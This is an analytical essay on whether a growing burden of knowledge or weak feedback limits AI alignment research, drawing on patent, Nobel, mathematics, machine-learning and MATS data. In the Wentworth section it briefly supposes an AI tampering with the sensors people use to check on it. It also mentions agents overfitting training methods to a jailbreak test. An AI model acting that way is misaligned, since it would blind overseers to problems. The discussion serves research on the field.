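In Jones's formula, the depth of knowledge needed to enter a field grows with the state of its technology, so newcomers can quickly reach open questions in a field that has achieved little. Easy entry can therefore be a sign of slow progress. It can also mean that newcomers start on the shallow part of the problem and stay there.

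Christiano said that alignment researchers had not yet settled what a superintelligent AI should do, so as well as solving the problem, "we're going to be defining that problem". He and MIRI disagreed about where to begin. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that people could make systems like today's safe, while MIRI thought the attempt would very likely fail. He estimated a 50–60% chance that, in 50 years, he would turn out to have been clearly right, and a 10–20% chance that MIRI would. A newcomer could join either side after little study, but could also spend a career on the wrong approach.

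Work on one side also helps the other less than it might. Christiano guessed that MIRI's research was several times less effective at answering his questions than research aimed directly at them, though probably not as much as five times. Suppose the factor is three, and 100 researchers divide evenly between the two programmes. Each programme then benefits from the equivalent of about 67 researchers instead of 100. A field with agreed foundations would lose less this way, but newcomers would have more established material to learn and would need longer to learn it.

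The ideas newcomers learn quickly can be wrong. Christiano complained that many people in the effective altruism movement pictured an AI as a machine given an explicit goal. He thought this described most real systems poorly and blamed it partly on a garbled version of MIRI's early ideas. People who learned this picture spent little time on their initial training but later had to unlearn some of it.

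One commenter on Soares's argument imagined a fifth of all capabilities researchers moving into alignment for five years. The commenter expected them to make little progress at first, because they would have nothing concrete to work on and would not know what future systems would look like. These researchers already know machine learning, so if they would still struggle, more training would not be enough to help them.

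## The case that weak feedback, not slow learning, limits alignment research

Skilled machine-learning researchers might also struggle in alignment because they could not tell whether their ideas worked. Capabilities researchers usually have a feedback signal, a measurement that shows whether an idea works. They can change how a model learns, train a small version and see whether it scores better. Someone with a plan for controlling machines far smarter than people has no such machine to test it on. If weak feedback is what holds alignment back, even fully trained researchers will make slow progress, and better textbooks won't help much.

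Suppose one idea in ten is good. If a test passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, half of the ideas that pass are good. If a weaker test passes 60% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones, only 14% of those that pass are good, hardly better than the 10% with no test. The damage grows when researchers build on one another's results. If a finding depends on three accepted ideas, the chance that all three are good is 12.5% with the better test and 0.3% with the weaker one.

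Slow feedback also delays research when each attempt depends on the previous result. Ten attempts in a row take ten weeks if each result takes a week, and five years if each takes six months. Some of the long serial chains that Soares describes could be of this kind.

### Three ways of judging research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can judge it, to work out which parts of alignment research AI could take over. The sorting applies equally well to human researchers.

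Work is easiest to judge when it raises or lowers a number. His example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave that word a 25% chance, the loss is 1.39, and if it gave it a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. Two teams who disagree about a training method can try both and compare the losses.

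Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge. Biologists argue about whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can usually derive a prediction and run another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields where these are scarce seem weaker to him. For instance, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

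Carlsmith calls research conceptual if there is no way to test its claims, so people can only think and argue about them. He gives philosophy and futurism as examples, and thinks humans have a pretty weak record of judging such work. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, however much thought it took, because other people could check its predictions.

A new attention mechanism is a capabilities project at the easy end of this scale, since its inventors can measure its effect on the loss. Making a chatbot less sycophantic, or less ready to agree with users who are wrong, is alignment research near the same end. Researchers can count how often the chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure, before and after training. Debate was at the hard end when researchers proposed it in 2018, because people could do little more than reason about whether the honest side would win. Models have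 since become good enough for experiments, which moves debate towards the easy end. But experimenters can score a debate only if somebody knows the right answer, and debate is meant to help people judge questions they cannot answer themselves.

The two fields overlap on this scale. Carlsmith notes that capabilities researchers also have to choose between experiments and interpret unclear results, and that trouble judging work slows them down too. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that tasks without clear criteria are more common in alignment, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves.

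Alignment researchers therefore measure a substitute, which can mislead them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that when AI agents tuned training methods to a single test of whether a model resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into giving harmful answers), the methods produced almost no improvement on average on other such tests.

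### Alice and Bob

Weak feedback can also change which problems people work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. To explain how this happened, he imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees from a middling university, who each join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant.

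Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check. After a few months she understands much better why this is hard, but she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and has some small results after the same few months, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's opinion, Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether alignment succeeds.

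A field can shift toward easy problems even if nobody prefers them. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 80% of those on easy problems stay, compared with 20% of those on hard ones. After two years, 32 people are working on easy problems and two on hard ones, although nobody has switched.

Bob does well because his funders can see that he is producing something but not whether it makes AI safer. If they could measure that, they would stop funding him once they saw that his results didn't matter, and they might keep funding Alice for showing that an approach fails. Companies can make the same mistake. Wentworth describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, so the executive adopts the other's theory. With better feedback,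 somebody could show the executive which thinker was right.

Wentworth thinks this selection is the largest part of the explanation, but he also describes a psychological part. Another newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so they never see the problem. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without reliable sensors, finds nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She may then tell herself that her work will help with near-term AIs, and that those AIs will solve the harder problem.

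His remedy, however, is mostly about knowledge. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical background of a physics postdoc, and that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". He explained in a comment that people usually find a way into these problems by noticing a similarity to something they already know and borrowing its tools. In Jones's model this would be a high β, meaning that breadth matters a great deal. In Wentworth's view, then, weak feedback lets people who work on easy problems fill the field, and a heavy burden of knowledge keeps most of them from solving the hard ones.

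### Are the easy problems the wrong ones?

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, since selection would favour them whether or not they were. One commenter thought something like this had happened in capabilities research. Some language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers and saw making them bigger as a way of avoiding the real problem of understanding, but it turned out to be real progress. Wentworth replied that every field produces plenty of bad work, but in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. The commenter answered that capabilities research had been no different, since many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and few people noticed the GPT-3 paper when it came out.

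This comparison may help the case for weak feedback more than it hurts it. Larger models kept scoring better, which made the sceptics' position harder to defend. A mistaken idea about how to align superhuman AI could last much longer, because there are no comparable scores to show that it is wrong.

People who stay with hard problems can also waste their time. Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong. Some will spend years on a problem that doesn't matter or an approach that cannot work. The commenter guessed that this wasted effort had done about as much harm as the pull of easy problems. If so, more people like Alice would not be enough, because they would also need a way to find out when they had chosen badly.

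Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs, but someone from the MATS side replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of MATS participants over roughly the last four programmes. One reader doubted that people shy away from hard problems as Carol does, arguing that the field rewards anyone who describes a new difficulty. Another insisted that they do, and said that five years earlier researchers had been more open about finding the real problems too hard and needing to eat and have friends.

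A comment in *Eli's shortform feed* calls the idea that feedback is weak something of a myth and says that people can get good feedback on alignment ideas if they make the effort. It suggests a "maker-breaker" exercise, in which one side proposes a solution and the other tries to break it. This can expose bad ideas but is worse at confirming sound ones, since a proposal may survive only because its critics were not good enough. The exercise also needs critics who know enough to find the flaw, so a heavy burden of knowledge would make this kind of feedback scarcer.

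Knowledge affects feedback in ordinary science too. A reader of Carlsmith's essay looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. The reader thought the lower figure measured how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, which some scientists had mistaken for reabsorption. A researcher who did not think of drift would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a precise measurement.

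### The same facts under two explanations

Weak feedback alone could produce much of what looks like the effect of a heavy burden of knowledge. Five researchers who had learned everything their field has to teach but could not test their ideas might go on disagreeing, because they would have no results to show which of them was wrong. Each might start a separate programme, as the research leaders Soares describes did. The field would also advance slowly, because nobody would know which findings were safe to build on.

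Soares's history of mathematics and physics also fits this reading. The founders' slightly wrong concepts may last a generation only because nobody has found an experiment or proof that exposes them. If so, better feedback would get them corrected sooner, even if each generation had just as much to learn.

Short entry times don't show which explanation is right either. They may mean there is little to learn. But if feedback is weak, it is hard to tell who has reached the frontier, and a newcomer with a confident but mistaken theory may look ready.

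### How to tell them apart

If alignment researchers disagree because each knows only part of the field, they should agree more as they learn more. Somebody could test this by asking 20 newcomers and 20 people with ten years' experience to rank the same 30 research proposals independently. The experienced researchers' rankings should be much more alike than the newcomers' if the main problem is a lack of knowledge, but if it is weak feedback, there should be about as much disagreement within each group.

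The little evidence available slightly favours weak feedback. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both worked on alignment for years when Christiano published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Carlsmith observes that people still disagree about which existing alignment research is good. But newcomers may disagree even more, and nobody seems to have compared them with experienced researchers.

Even if experienced researchers did agree more, that might be because they had the same mentors or because people who disagreed had left the field, as Alice did, rather than because they knew more. A better study would wait several years and check whose rankings had predicted which proposals succeeded. This would be more practical for ideas that people can test later than for conceptual work, where somebody would still have to decide what counts as success.

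Debate could help distinguish the two explanations because it has become easier to test. Easier testing improves feedback while leaving the amount people must learn roughly the same. If researchers who trained long before this change quickly came to agree about debate and made faster progress on it, that would suggest that weak feedback had been holding them back. If progress sped up only after people had studied for longer, the burden of knowledge would be the better explanation.

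Researchers could also compare projects within alignment. Suppose people with similar training work on sycophancy and on theories of how minds pursue goals, and the sycophancy researchers make more progress. Better feedback is a natural explanation, since training cannot explain the gap. However, progress on sycophancy is also easier to see because it can be reported as a number, so the theorists may be doing better than they appear to.

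Team size is also evidence, because a heavy burden of knowledge gives specialists a reason to work together that weak feedback does not. If alignment researchers worked in small teams and did not agree more as they gained experience, weak feedback would be the more likely explanation, unless they had worked only on narrow problems.

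## Evidence from inventors, prizewinners and mathematicians

Economists can check some of Jones's predictions outside AI using patent and journal records of who worked with whom, on what and when. Most of these records fit a rising burden of knowledge, but they usually show only that several trends are correlated. One study, of mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union, comes close to showing that new knowledge caused changes in team size and specialisation, but it did not measure training time.

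### Inventors

Jones tested his model on US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average team grew from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors over those years. Teams grew in all 36 technology categories he examined, and in companies, government and other settings. In the United States, they grew by about 17% per decade.

Patents do not give inventors' ages, so Jones took 224,152 inventors whose postcodes he had and looked them up by name on a public website of birth dates. He found a unique match for about a quarter of them, some 55,000 people. He then treated the first patent in the records as a person's first invention. Because older inventors may have patents that predate the records, he counted only people who first appeared after 1985 and were then between 25 and 35. Their average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The full rise may have been larger, because the count leaves out anyone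 whose training delayed their first patent past 35.

Jones measured specialisation by how often an inventor's next patent fell in a different field. He included only people who invented alone, because someone in a team can patent in a new field when a colleague knows it. He also compared only patents applied for within three years of each other, because people switch fields more often when more time passes between patents. The chance of switching fell by about 6% per decade, and it fell in 34 of the 36 categories.

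Differences between fields also matched the model. In 30 of the 36 categories, people typically made their first invention at 29, whether they worked on nuclear technology or furniture. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Jones measured the knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less. But a one standard deviation increase in this measure raised the age at first invention by at most 0.1 years. The ten-year age window makes the average ages look alike, though Jones got the same result with other windows.

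His sample of ages covers only 7.5% of US inventors and is not random. A patent gives the inventor's postcode only if the inventor has not signed the rights over to somebody else, such as an employer. The sample therefore consists of people who had worked independently at least once. Adjusting for this barely changed the age results.

None of this evidence establishes causation. The best reason to take the patent evidence seriously is that inventors became both older at their first invention and more specialized, a combination that rising incomes alone would not easily produce.

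The effect on output could still be small. Inventors' chance of switching fields fell by 6% per decade. If their breadth shrank as fast, and β, the exponent on breadth, is 0.5, output per person would fall by about 3% per decade. After four decades, a company would need about 13% more researchers to get the same results. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that chipmakers needed 18 times as many over roughly that period. Field-switching is a rough proxy for breadth, and this estimate leaves out the years people lose to longer training. But even if the true effect were several times larger, it would not explain most of the fall in chip researchers' productivity.

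### Prizewinners and the quantum exception

In separate work, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, then studied 525 Nobel laureates. They used historical and biographical sources to work out when each laureate did the prizewinning work, because the prize itself can come decades later. The average ages were:

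| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

These figures compare only the start and end of the period and leave out the inventors, so they need not match the six-year rise. Differences between the three fields explained about 2.5% of the variation in laureates' ages, while changes over time within fields explained about 12%. That fits the prediction that training evens out across fields, although most of the variation comes from differences between individuals.

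Age at a Nobel-winning discovery is a poor measure of entry time, however, because few laureates win for their first paper. Laureates who received their highest degree a year later made their discovery only about 0.3 years later on average. At that rate, four extra years of study would account for little more than one year of the rise in age at discovery. The kind of work matters too, since theorists made their discoveries about 4.4 years younger than experimenters.

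Before 1905, 60% of physics laureates did their prizewinning work before they were 40. Jones and Weinberg estimate that this share peaked at 78% in 1934 and then fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no such peak. By the time of the peak, physicists had replaced much of classical physics with quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Two years later he produced one of the founding works of quantum mechanics. Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prizewinning work at 25 and 26.

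The revolution seems to have let young physicists skip part of what their teachers had to learn. Jones and Weinberg checked this against the 100 most-cited physics papers of each year and found that physicists' reliance on recent work, compared with other sciences, peaked in about 1935. Individual physicists also turned to newer work during their careers, so the change did not come only from young people replacing old ones. Theory was also unusually common in those years, which by itself would lower the average age, but the same age pattern appears among theorists and experimenters separately.

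Jones and Weinberg leave the cause open. The revolution may have made it easier to do important work young, or an unusual number of gifted young people may have entered physics and made the revolution. Even if the revolution did lighten the burden, the effect was temporary, because by the end of the century physics laureates were older than those in chemistry or medicine.

### Mathematicians

Scientists work in large teams partly to share expensive equipment, but teams have also grown in mathematics, which needs little equipment. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) quotes figures from Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007). Over the second half of the twentieth century, the share of mathematical work done in teams rose from 19% to 57%, and the average team grew from 1.22 to 1.84 people. Teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science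 and engineering, all 54 fields of social science, and 24 of 27 fields of the arts and humanities.

A trend this widespread could have many causes. Email and cheap travel made it easier to work together. Laboratories may now give authorship to people they would once have thanked in a footnote. Researchers who need publications to keep their jobs may spread their risk by joining several projects.

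Ages are harder to collect than author counts because journals do not usually print authors' birth dates. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) covers 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading journals. In his doctoral thesis, *Die Last des Wissens* ("The Burden of Knowledge"), Brendel (2018) found ages for 840 mathematicians who published their first article in the journals he studied between the ages of 25 and 45. Their average age at that first article was 28.3 in 1950, in the early thirties during the 1960s, and 33.4 in 2013. It rose by about 0.8 to 1.1 years per decade, depending on which other factors he accounted for, though the rise slowed in later years.

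First-time authors were about 1.2 years older for each additional author on the article. Brendel could not tell whether this was because hard problems need both more people and more time, or because slower starters look for more help.

Brendel found similar trends among economists. Their average age at first article rose from 32.5 in 1970 to 37.2 in 2014. Among those who published their first two solo articles within three years of each other, the share who switched fields between the two fell from 33% in 1973 to 14% in 2014. Changes in who publishes where explain part of the rise in age, which was about 0.8 years per decade before he adjusted for journal, field, institution and similar factors, and just under 0.6 afterwards.

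### A sudden increase in what there was to know

The Soviet Union was a world leader in mathematics, but its government stopped most mathematicians from travelling or publishing abroad. When this isolation ended around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had more to learn, and much more in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues used this as a natural experiment.

The study compared three subfields in which Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong, such as partial differential equations, with three in which they had been weak, such as commutative algebra. It excluded every paper with a Soviet author, so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians would not count as growth. In the strong subfields, the average team grew from 1.34 people in the 20 years before 1990 to 1.78 in the 20 years after. In the weak ones, it grew from 1.26 to 1.55. If teams in the strong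 subfields had grown at the same rate as those in the weak ones, they would have averaged about 1.65 people, and the actual average was 8% higher than that.

The gap between the two groups was stable until 1990 and then began to widen. That timing makes email or new habits of authorship a less likely explanation, because easier communication should have affected both groups, with no sudden change at that point. In a sample of 1,012 papers, authors in the strong subfields also began to cite more Soviet work, so they were evidently using the new knowledge.

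Mathematicians in the strong subfields also specialised more. Agrawal and colleagues counted how many areas each author had published in over the previous five years, and this number fell by about 7% more in the strong subfields than in the weak ones. When they followed the same people over time, the extra fall was only about 1%. Most of the extra fall seems to have come from a change in who was publishing, rather than from established mathematicians narrowing their work. This is roughly what Jones's model predicts, because people in it choose their breadth at the start of their careers.

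Competition for jobs could also explain the larger teams, because Soviet mathematicians emigrated as well as publishing their results. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the new arrivals became less productive, and that more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. People who fear for their jobs might form teams to reduce the risk of having nothing to publish. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japanese journals, since there is no record of Soviet mathematicians moving to Japan in significant numbers. Teams there grew by about 7% more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong. This makes competition a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because mathematicians compete for jobs internationally.

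The result also depends somewhat on how the subfields are compared. It held when Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three, five or ten subfields with all the others, though the effect was about half as large. When they used the full ranking of 33 subfields, the effect was statistically significant only in the Japanese journals.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a growing body of knowledge makes people specialise and work together. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis kept that interpretation in the journal version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016). They roughly estimate that new knowledge explains about 24% of team growth in the strong subfields. The share could be lower in fields where expensive equipment also encourages teamwork. People might also absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one.

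We can learn less about output from the Soviet case. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the immigrants greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced in America. A heavier burden of knowledge could be one reason, but so could a limited number of jobs and journal pages.

### Tabarrok's objections

In *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that researchers are getting older, teams larger and fields narrower, but doubts that accumulated knowledge is the reason.

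One of his objections is that new knowledge often replaces old knowledge. His examples include astronomers who no longer had to learn Ptolemy's loops, chemists who abandoned alchemy, and mathematicians who replaced geometric methods with symbolic algebra, and he believes there are thousands of such cases. The commenter quoted earlier replied that clean replacements are rare. The Nobel data give each of them some support. Quantum mechanics seems to have made it easier to start young, but it is the only clear case in a century of physics, chemistry and medicine. If clean replacements were common, laureates' ages should have dipped more often.

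Tabarrok also argues that specialisation can speed research up. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer can buy a laptop without learning how its chips work. The price of each tool includes the cost of the knowledge that went into it. Mathematicians similarly use theorems without having studied their proofs. A newcomer has to learn only what other people can't supply in a usable form, so the burden shouldn't be equated with the total amount that humanity knows.

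Mathematicians in the Soviet experiment could cite Soviet theorems, yet they still worked in larger teams, which shows that packaging has limits. But larger teams do not prove that progress is slower. If two specialists can solve a problem in a quarter of the time one generalist would need, their field has gained from specialisation.

His remaining objection is that academic institutions may have produced the trends. Universities and journals are exclusive, so they add hurdles as the number of applicants grows, and young people take longer to get past them. This could explain much of the rise in age that Brendel found, because mathematicians may be ready to publish years before a leading journal accepts their work. It explains the ages of Jones's inventors less well, since the inventors whose ages he found had at least sometimes worked outside large organisations. It also doesn't explain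 why teams grew faster in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong, unless institutions changed more in those subfields.

A reader of Tabarrok's post asked whether the data on age and team size allowed for ageing populations and population growth. Jones and Weinberg found that demographic change did not explain the decline in early discoveries among laureates. A study quoted on the blog Nintil found that the ageing of the general workforce explained 13% of the rise in scientists' average age. It also found that scientists' average age would eventually rise about five years above its 1993 level if people kept entering and leaving science at the same rates. A profession that has recently hired many young people will grow older for decades, even if newcomers train no longer than before.

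This is a problem for studies that average the ages of all authors. For example, *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (2025) reports that the average age of authors in three leading economics journals has risen almost steadily since the 1960s. They might be training longer or just staying in research longer. Age at first publication avoids most of this problem, so Brendel's figures for economists are better evidence of a burden.

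### Beginners and generalists

In a study of 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020, *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) found that teams with a larger share of beginners, defined as authors with no earlier publications, wrote more disruptive papers. A paper's disruption score is high when later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades. These teams also drew on less popular sources and combined them in more unusual ways. If newcomers needed to master a lot of earlier work, we might instead expect teams full of beginners to produce little that is new.

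The correlation is small and may not be causal. It was 0.11 between the share of beginners and the disruption ranking, so the share of beginners explains about 1% of the differences in ranking between papers. Beginners may more often work on new topics, where there is less earlier work to cite. Their teams' papers also received fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive papers were well cited.

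A doctoral student may study for five years before publishing anything and would still count as a beginner. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that people need a long publishing career before they can contribute something new, but it does little to show how much they need to learn first. A better test of the burden would be whether beginners' advantage has shrunk as knowledge has grown. It could have shrunk even though it was positive in every decade.

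*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, June 2026) uses 49 million publications by 3 million scientists to measure how quickly people move into new fields as they publish more over their careers. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon entered about 65% more fields each time his number of papers doubled, compared with about 17% for a specialised physicist included as a contrast.

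Generalists were the quarter of scientists who spread out fastest, and specialists were the quarter who spread out slowest. Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, work became less disruptive with age, but the decline was slower for generalists. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists also published fewer papers. So whether breadth makes people more productive, which β measures in Jones's model, depends partly on whether productivity means the number of papers or how much those papers change a field.

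The share of generalists among new scientists fell in all ten disciplines between 1900 and 2020, most sharply in the natural sciences. A rising burden of knowledge would have this effect, because it makes it harder to master several fields. But employers who reward long publication lists would also discourage generalists, and supervisors tend to train students who work the way they do. Lin and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. Their results on ageing come only from people who started by about 1980, because later starters could not have had a 40-year career by 2020.

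Lin and colleagues found that papers citing more fields were less likely to be disruptive, which complicates the usual case for breadth. This may be because so much material is hard to combine. Teams with more generalists did better even when they cited the same number of fields. Lin and colleagues think the advantage comes from repeatedly being a newcomer, which keeps people from relying on what they learned as students. If so, short training can sometimes help, but only people who learn quickly can keep entering new fields.

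### When the burden rises and when it falls

Alignment research is only about two decades old, so rates from older fields do not transfer to it directly. At the rate Brendel found in mathematics, two decades would add 1.6 to 2.2 years to the time needed to enter the field. That increase alone is longer than the six to twelve months that one estimate gives for getting near the frontier of alignment. A mathematician's age at first article also includes time spent in school, at university and waiting for a journal's decision. The circumstances in which the burden grew or shrank are a better guide to alignment than the rates.

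The burden of knowledge grows when new results add to old ones and newcomers still need both. It can also grow because of work done elsewhere, as mathematicians found when Soviet research became available. Alignment researchers would similarly have more to learn if AI companies published the training methods they now keep secret, even if nobody had made any progress on alignment. The effect might take a long time to show up in collaboration records. In mathematics, the difference in team sizes took about eight years to become statistically clear, and AI methods can change several times in that period.

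A scientific revolution can reduce the burden only by making existing knowledge unnecessary. Alignment has less established theory to discard than physics had in 1920, so a better theory of alignment would save newcomers less learning. A revolution in how people build AI could save them more. In the earlier example of four units of machine learning and one of safety material, a simpler way of building models might cut the four units to two. That would reduce the burden by 50% in capabilities research but only 40% in alignment, so capabilities research would benefit more.

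Tools reduce the burden when people can use them without understanding how they work, which requires the tools to be reliable. If a capabilities researcher uses faulty software to train a model, the model's scores will often reveal the fault. An alignment researcher who uses a faulty tool to look for hidden goals may find none and have no other way to check. Until people can test such tools well, some alignment researchers will have to learn how the tools work.

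Better teaching can ease the burden of knowledge without any change in the science. Jones argues that if people learned fast enough, the burden could fall even while knowledge kept growing, though he expects human biology to set a limit. He lists teachers' pay and course design among the things governments could change. In alignment, Kidd found that mentors know a lot that newcomers can hardly learn elsewhere, so much of the gain could come from writing that knowledge down.

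## Training time and team size in alignment and in machine learning

Machine learning has good records of how many people write each paper and how many of those authors are new. For alignment, the best records come from one training programme and from a study that combined safety and ethics papers. None of this work compares the two fields directly or records how old people were when they first did notable work, so any comparison has to use measurements that only partly match.

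### More authors and more newcomers

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had about three times as many authors on average in 2024 as in 1987. The average reference list grew from about 11 entries to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 by 2024. Abstracts also became harder to read according to 15 standard formulas, which mostly reward short words and sentences. Titles now contain about ten times as many acronyms per word. Authors used 89% of NeurIPS acronyms fewer than ten times, so a newcomer who learns one will rarely see it again. But when Rangarajan and Krishnan had AI models rate the same abstracts, the readability ratings stayed about the same until 2022 and then rose.

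Teams have grown at other conferences too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the average number of authors per paper at AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI in general, rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. At conferences on the web and search, it rose from 3.1 to 5.1.

We would expect this if newcomers had more and more to learn. Yet the field is full of newcomers. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, studied everyone who posted computer science papers on arXiv, the main website for research papers that may not yet have been reviewed. Of the roughly 309,000 people who did so in 2025, two-thirds had posted their first such paper in 2022 or later. It is hard to see how so many people could have arrived so quickly if it took many years to learn enough to contribute.

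The field's growth partly explains why many 2025 authors had not published in 2021. The number of authors almost doubled between those years, so almost half of the 2025 authors would have been newcomers even if everyone from 2021 had published again. The actual share was higher because 56% of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025.

Many of the newcomers were also new only to the website. About three-quarters of those who arrived between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. Of those who had published only in other subjects, nearly three-quarters came from engineering, medicine or the life sciences. They may have had to learn machine learning, but they already knew how to do research. But people with no earlier publications on record are a growing share of newcomers. Their number grew about three times as fast over the same period as the number of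 people who had already published in computer science.

Newcomers also do less of the work on average. Li, Niu and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. In 2025, newcomers averaged 0.33 of a paper, the credit for being one of three authors on a single paper. People who had published in both 2021 and 2025 averaged 0.99.

A field can therefore have both large teams and many newcomers. In Jones's model, a person who knows only a small part of a field can contribute early if colleagues know the rest. A student might publish after a year by running experiments for a professor who spent 20 years learning which experiments are worth running. The student's entry time would be short by most measures, although the paper also required the professor's 20 years of learning.

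Experienced colleagues seem to help newcomers keep publishing. Among people publishing in computer science for the first time, those with an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those on teams made up entirely of first-timers (about 71% against 52%). The newcomers may have learned things from their colleagues that they could not have read anywhere, or experienced researchers may choose to work with the most promising newcomers.

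The length of reference lists is no better as a measure of the burden. NeurIPS published about 50 times as many papers in 2024 as in 1987, while reference lists grew at most five- or sixfold, so authors now cite a much smaller share of the available papers. That is consistent with growing specialisation, but it would also happen if most of the extra papers added little. Papers have also become much easier to find, and authors can cite them without reading them closely.

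### How customs and companies change team size

Rangarajan and Krishnan think NeurIPS teams grew partly because people collaborated more and partly because authorship customs became more generous. Suppose a student designs an experiment, an engineer supplies the code, a colleague labels the data and a professor comments on a draft. One research group might list only the student and the professor as authors, while another lists all four. The second paper has twice as many authors, although the four people's knowledge is the same in both cases.

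A few very long author lists can also inflate an average. One computer vision paper had 100 authors because it summarized a series of contests and listed the members of the participating teams. If nine papers have four authors each and a tenth has 100, the average is 13.6 but the median is four. In 2020–2024 the median was four or five in all five subfields that Li, Jin and colleagues examined, so teams of that size are normal even without the very long lists.

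Company research has larger teams than university research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort arXiv papers in the artificial intelligence category by their authors' employers. In 2025, university papers had 4.8 authors on average, company papers had 7.7, and joint papers had 7.0. The company average is erratic because a few papers have very long author lists. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, works out at about 24 authors for company papers, compared with 3.4 for university papers.

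Company involvement raises the average team size but accounts for little of its growth between 2021 and 2025. The average number of authors per paper rose by 27% over that period, from 4.4 to 5.5, and the average for university papers rose by 24%. Companies were involved in about 36% of papers in both years, a figure that includes Maganur and Kejriwal's estimates for employers they couldn't identify.

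If we compared an alignment paper by two university students with a company's report on a new model, capabilities research would look much deeper, but most of the difference might come from comparing a university with a company. Companies also keep many details of how they train their best models secret, so published papers leave out much of the work where specialisation is probably greatest.

### Getting into alignment research through MATS

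MATS, the programme Kidd helps run, places about 120 fellows with roughly 100 mentors in each round. The fullest account of who gets in is *MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026), a multi-part analysis. It is unsigned, but it very probably comes from MATS itself, because it draws on application records and mentors' private ratings and was meant to help design the next round of selection. Its tables are more useful than its written conclusions, which sometimes contradict them.

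For the summer 2026 round of MATS, 2,203 people applied. Mentors ranked 189 of them as candidates and MATS made 126 offers, according to *10.0 process & design questions*, a part of the analysis. That is about one offer for every 17 applicants. The number of places depends on money and on how many mentors are available, so this ratio does not show that the other applicants knew too little.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and concluded that selective hiring was keeping promising people out of the field and that AI automation was raising the hiring standard. If an AI agent can do the simple experiments that beginners used to do, beginners have to learn more before anyone has a reason to hire them. They would then take longer to enter the field even if its body of knowledge had stopped growing.

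The degrees that applicants hold are a rough guide to how much training they have had. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the selection analysis, gives these figures:

| Round | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| 7 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
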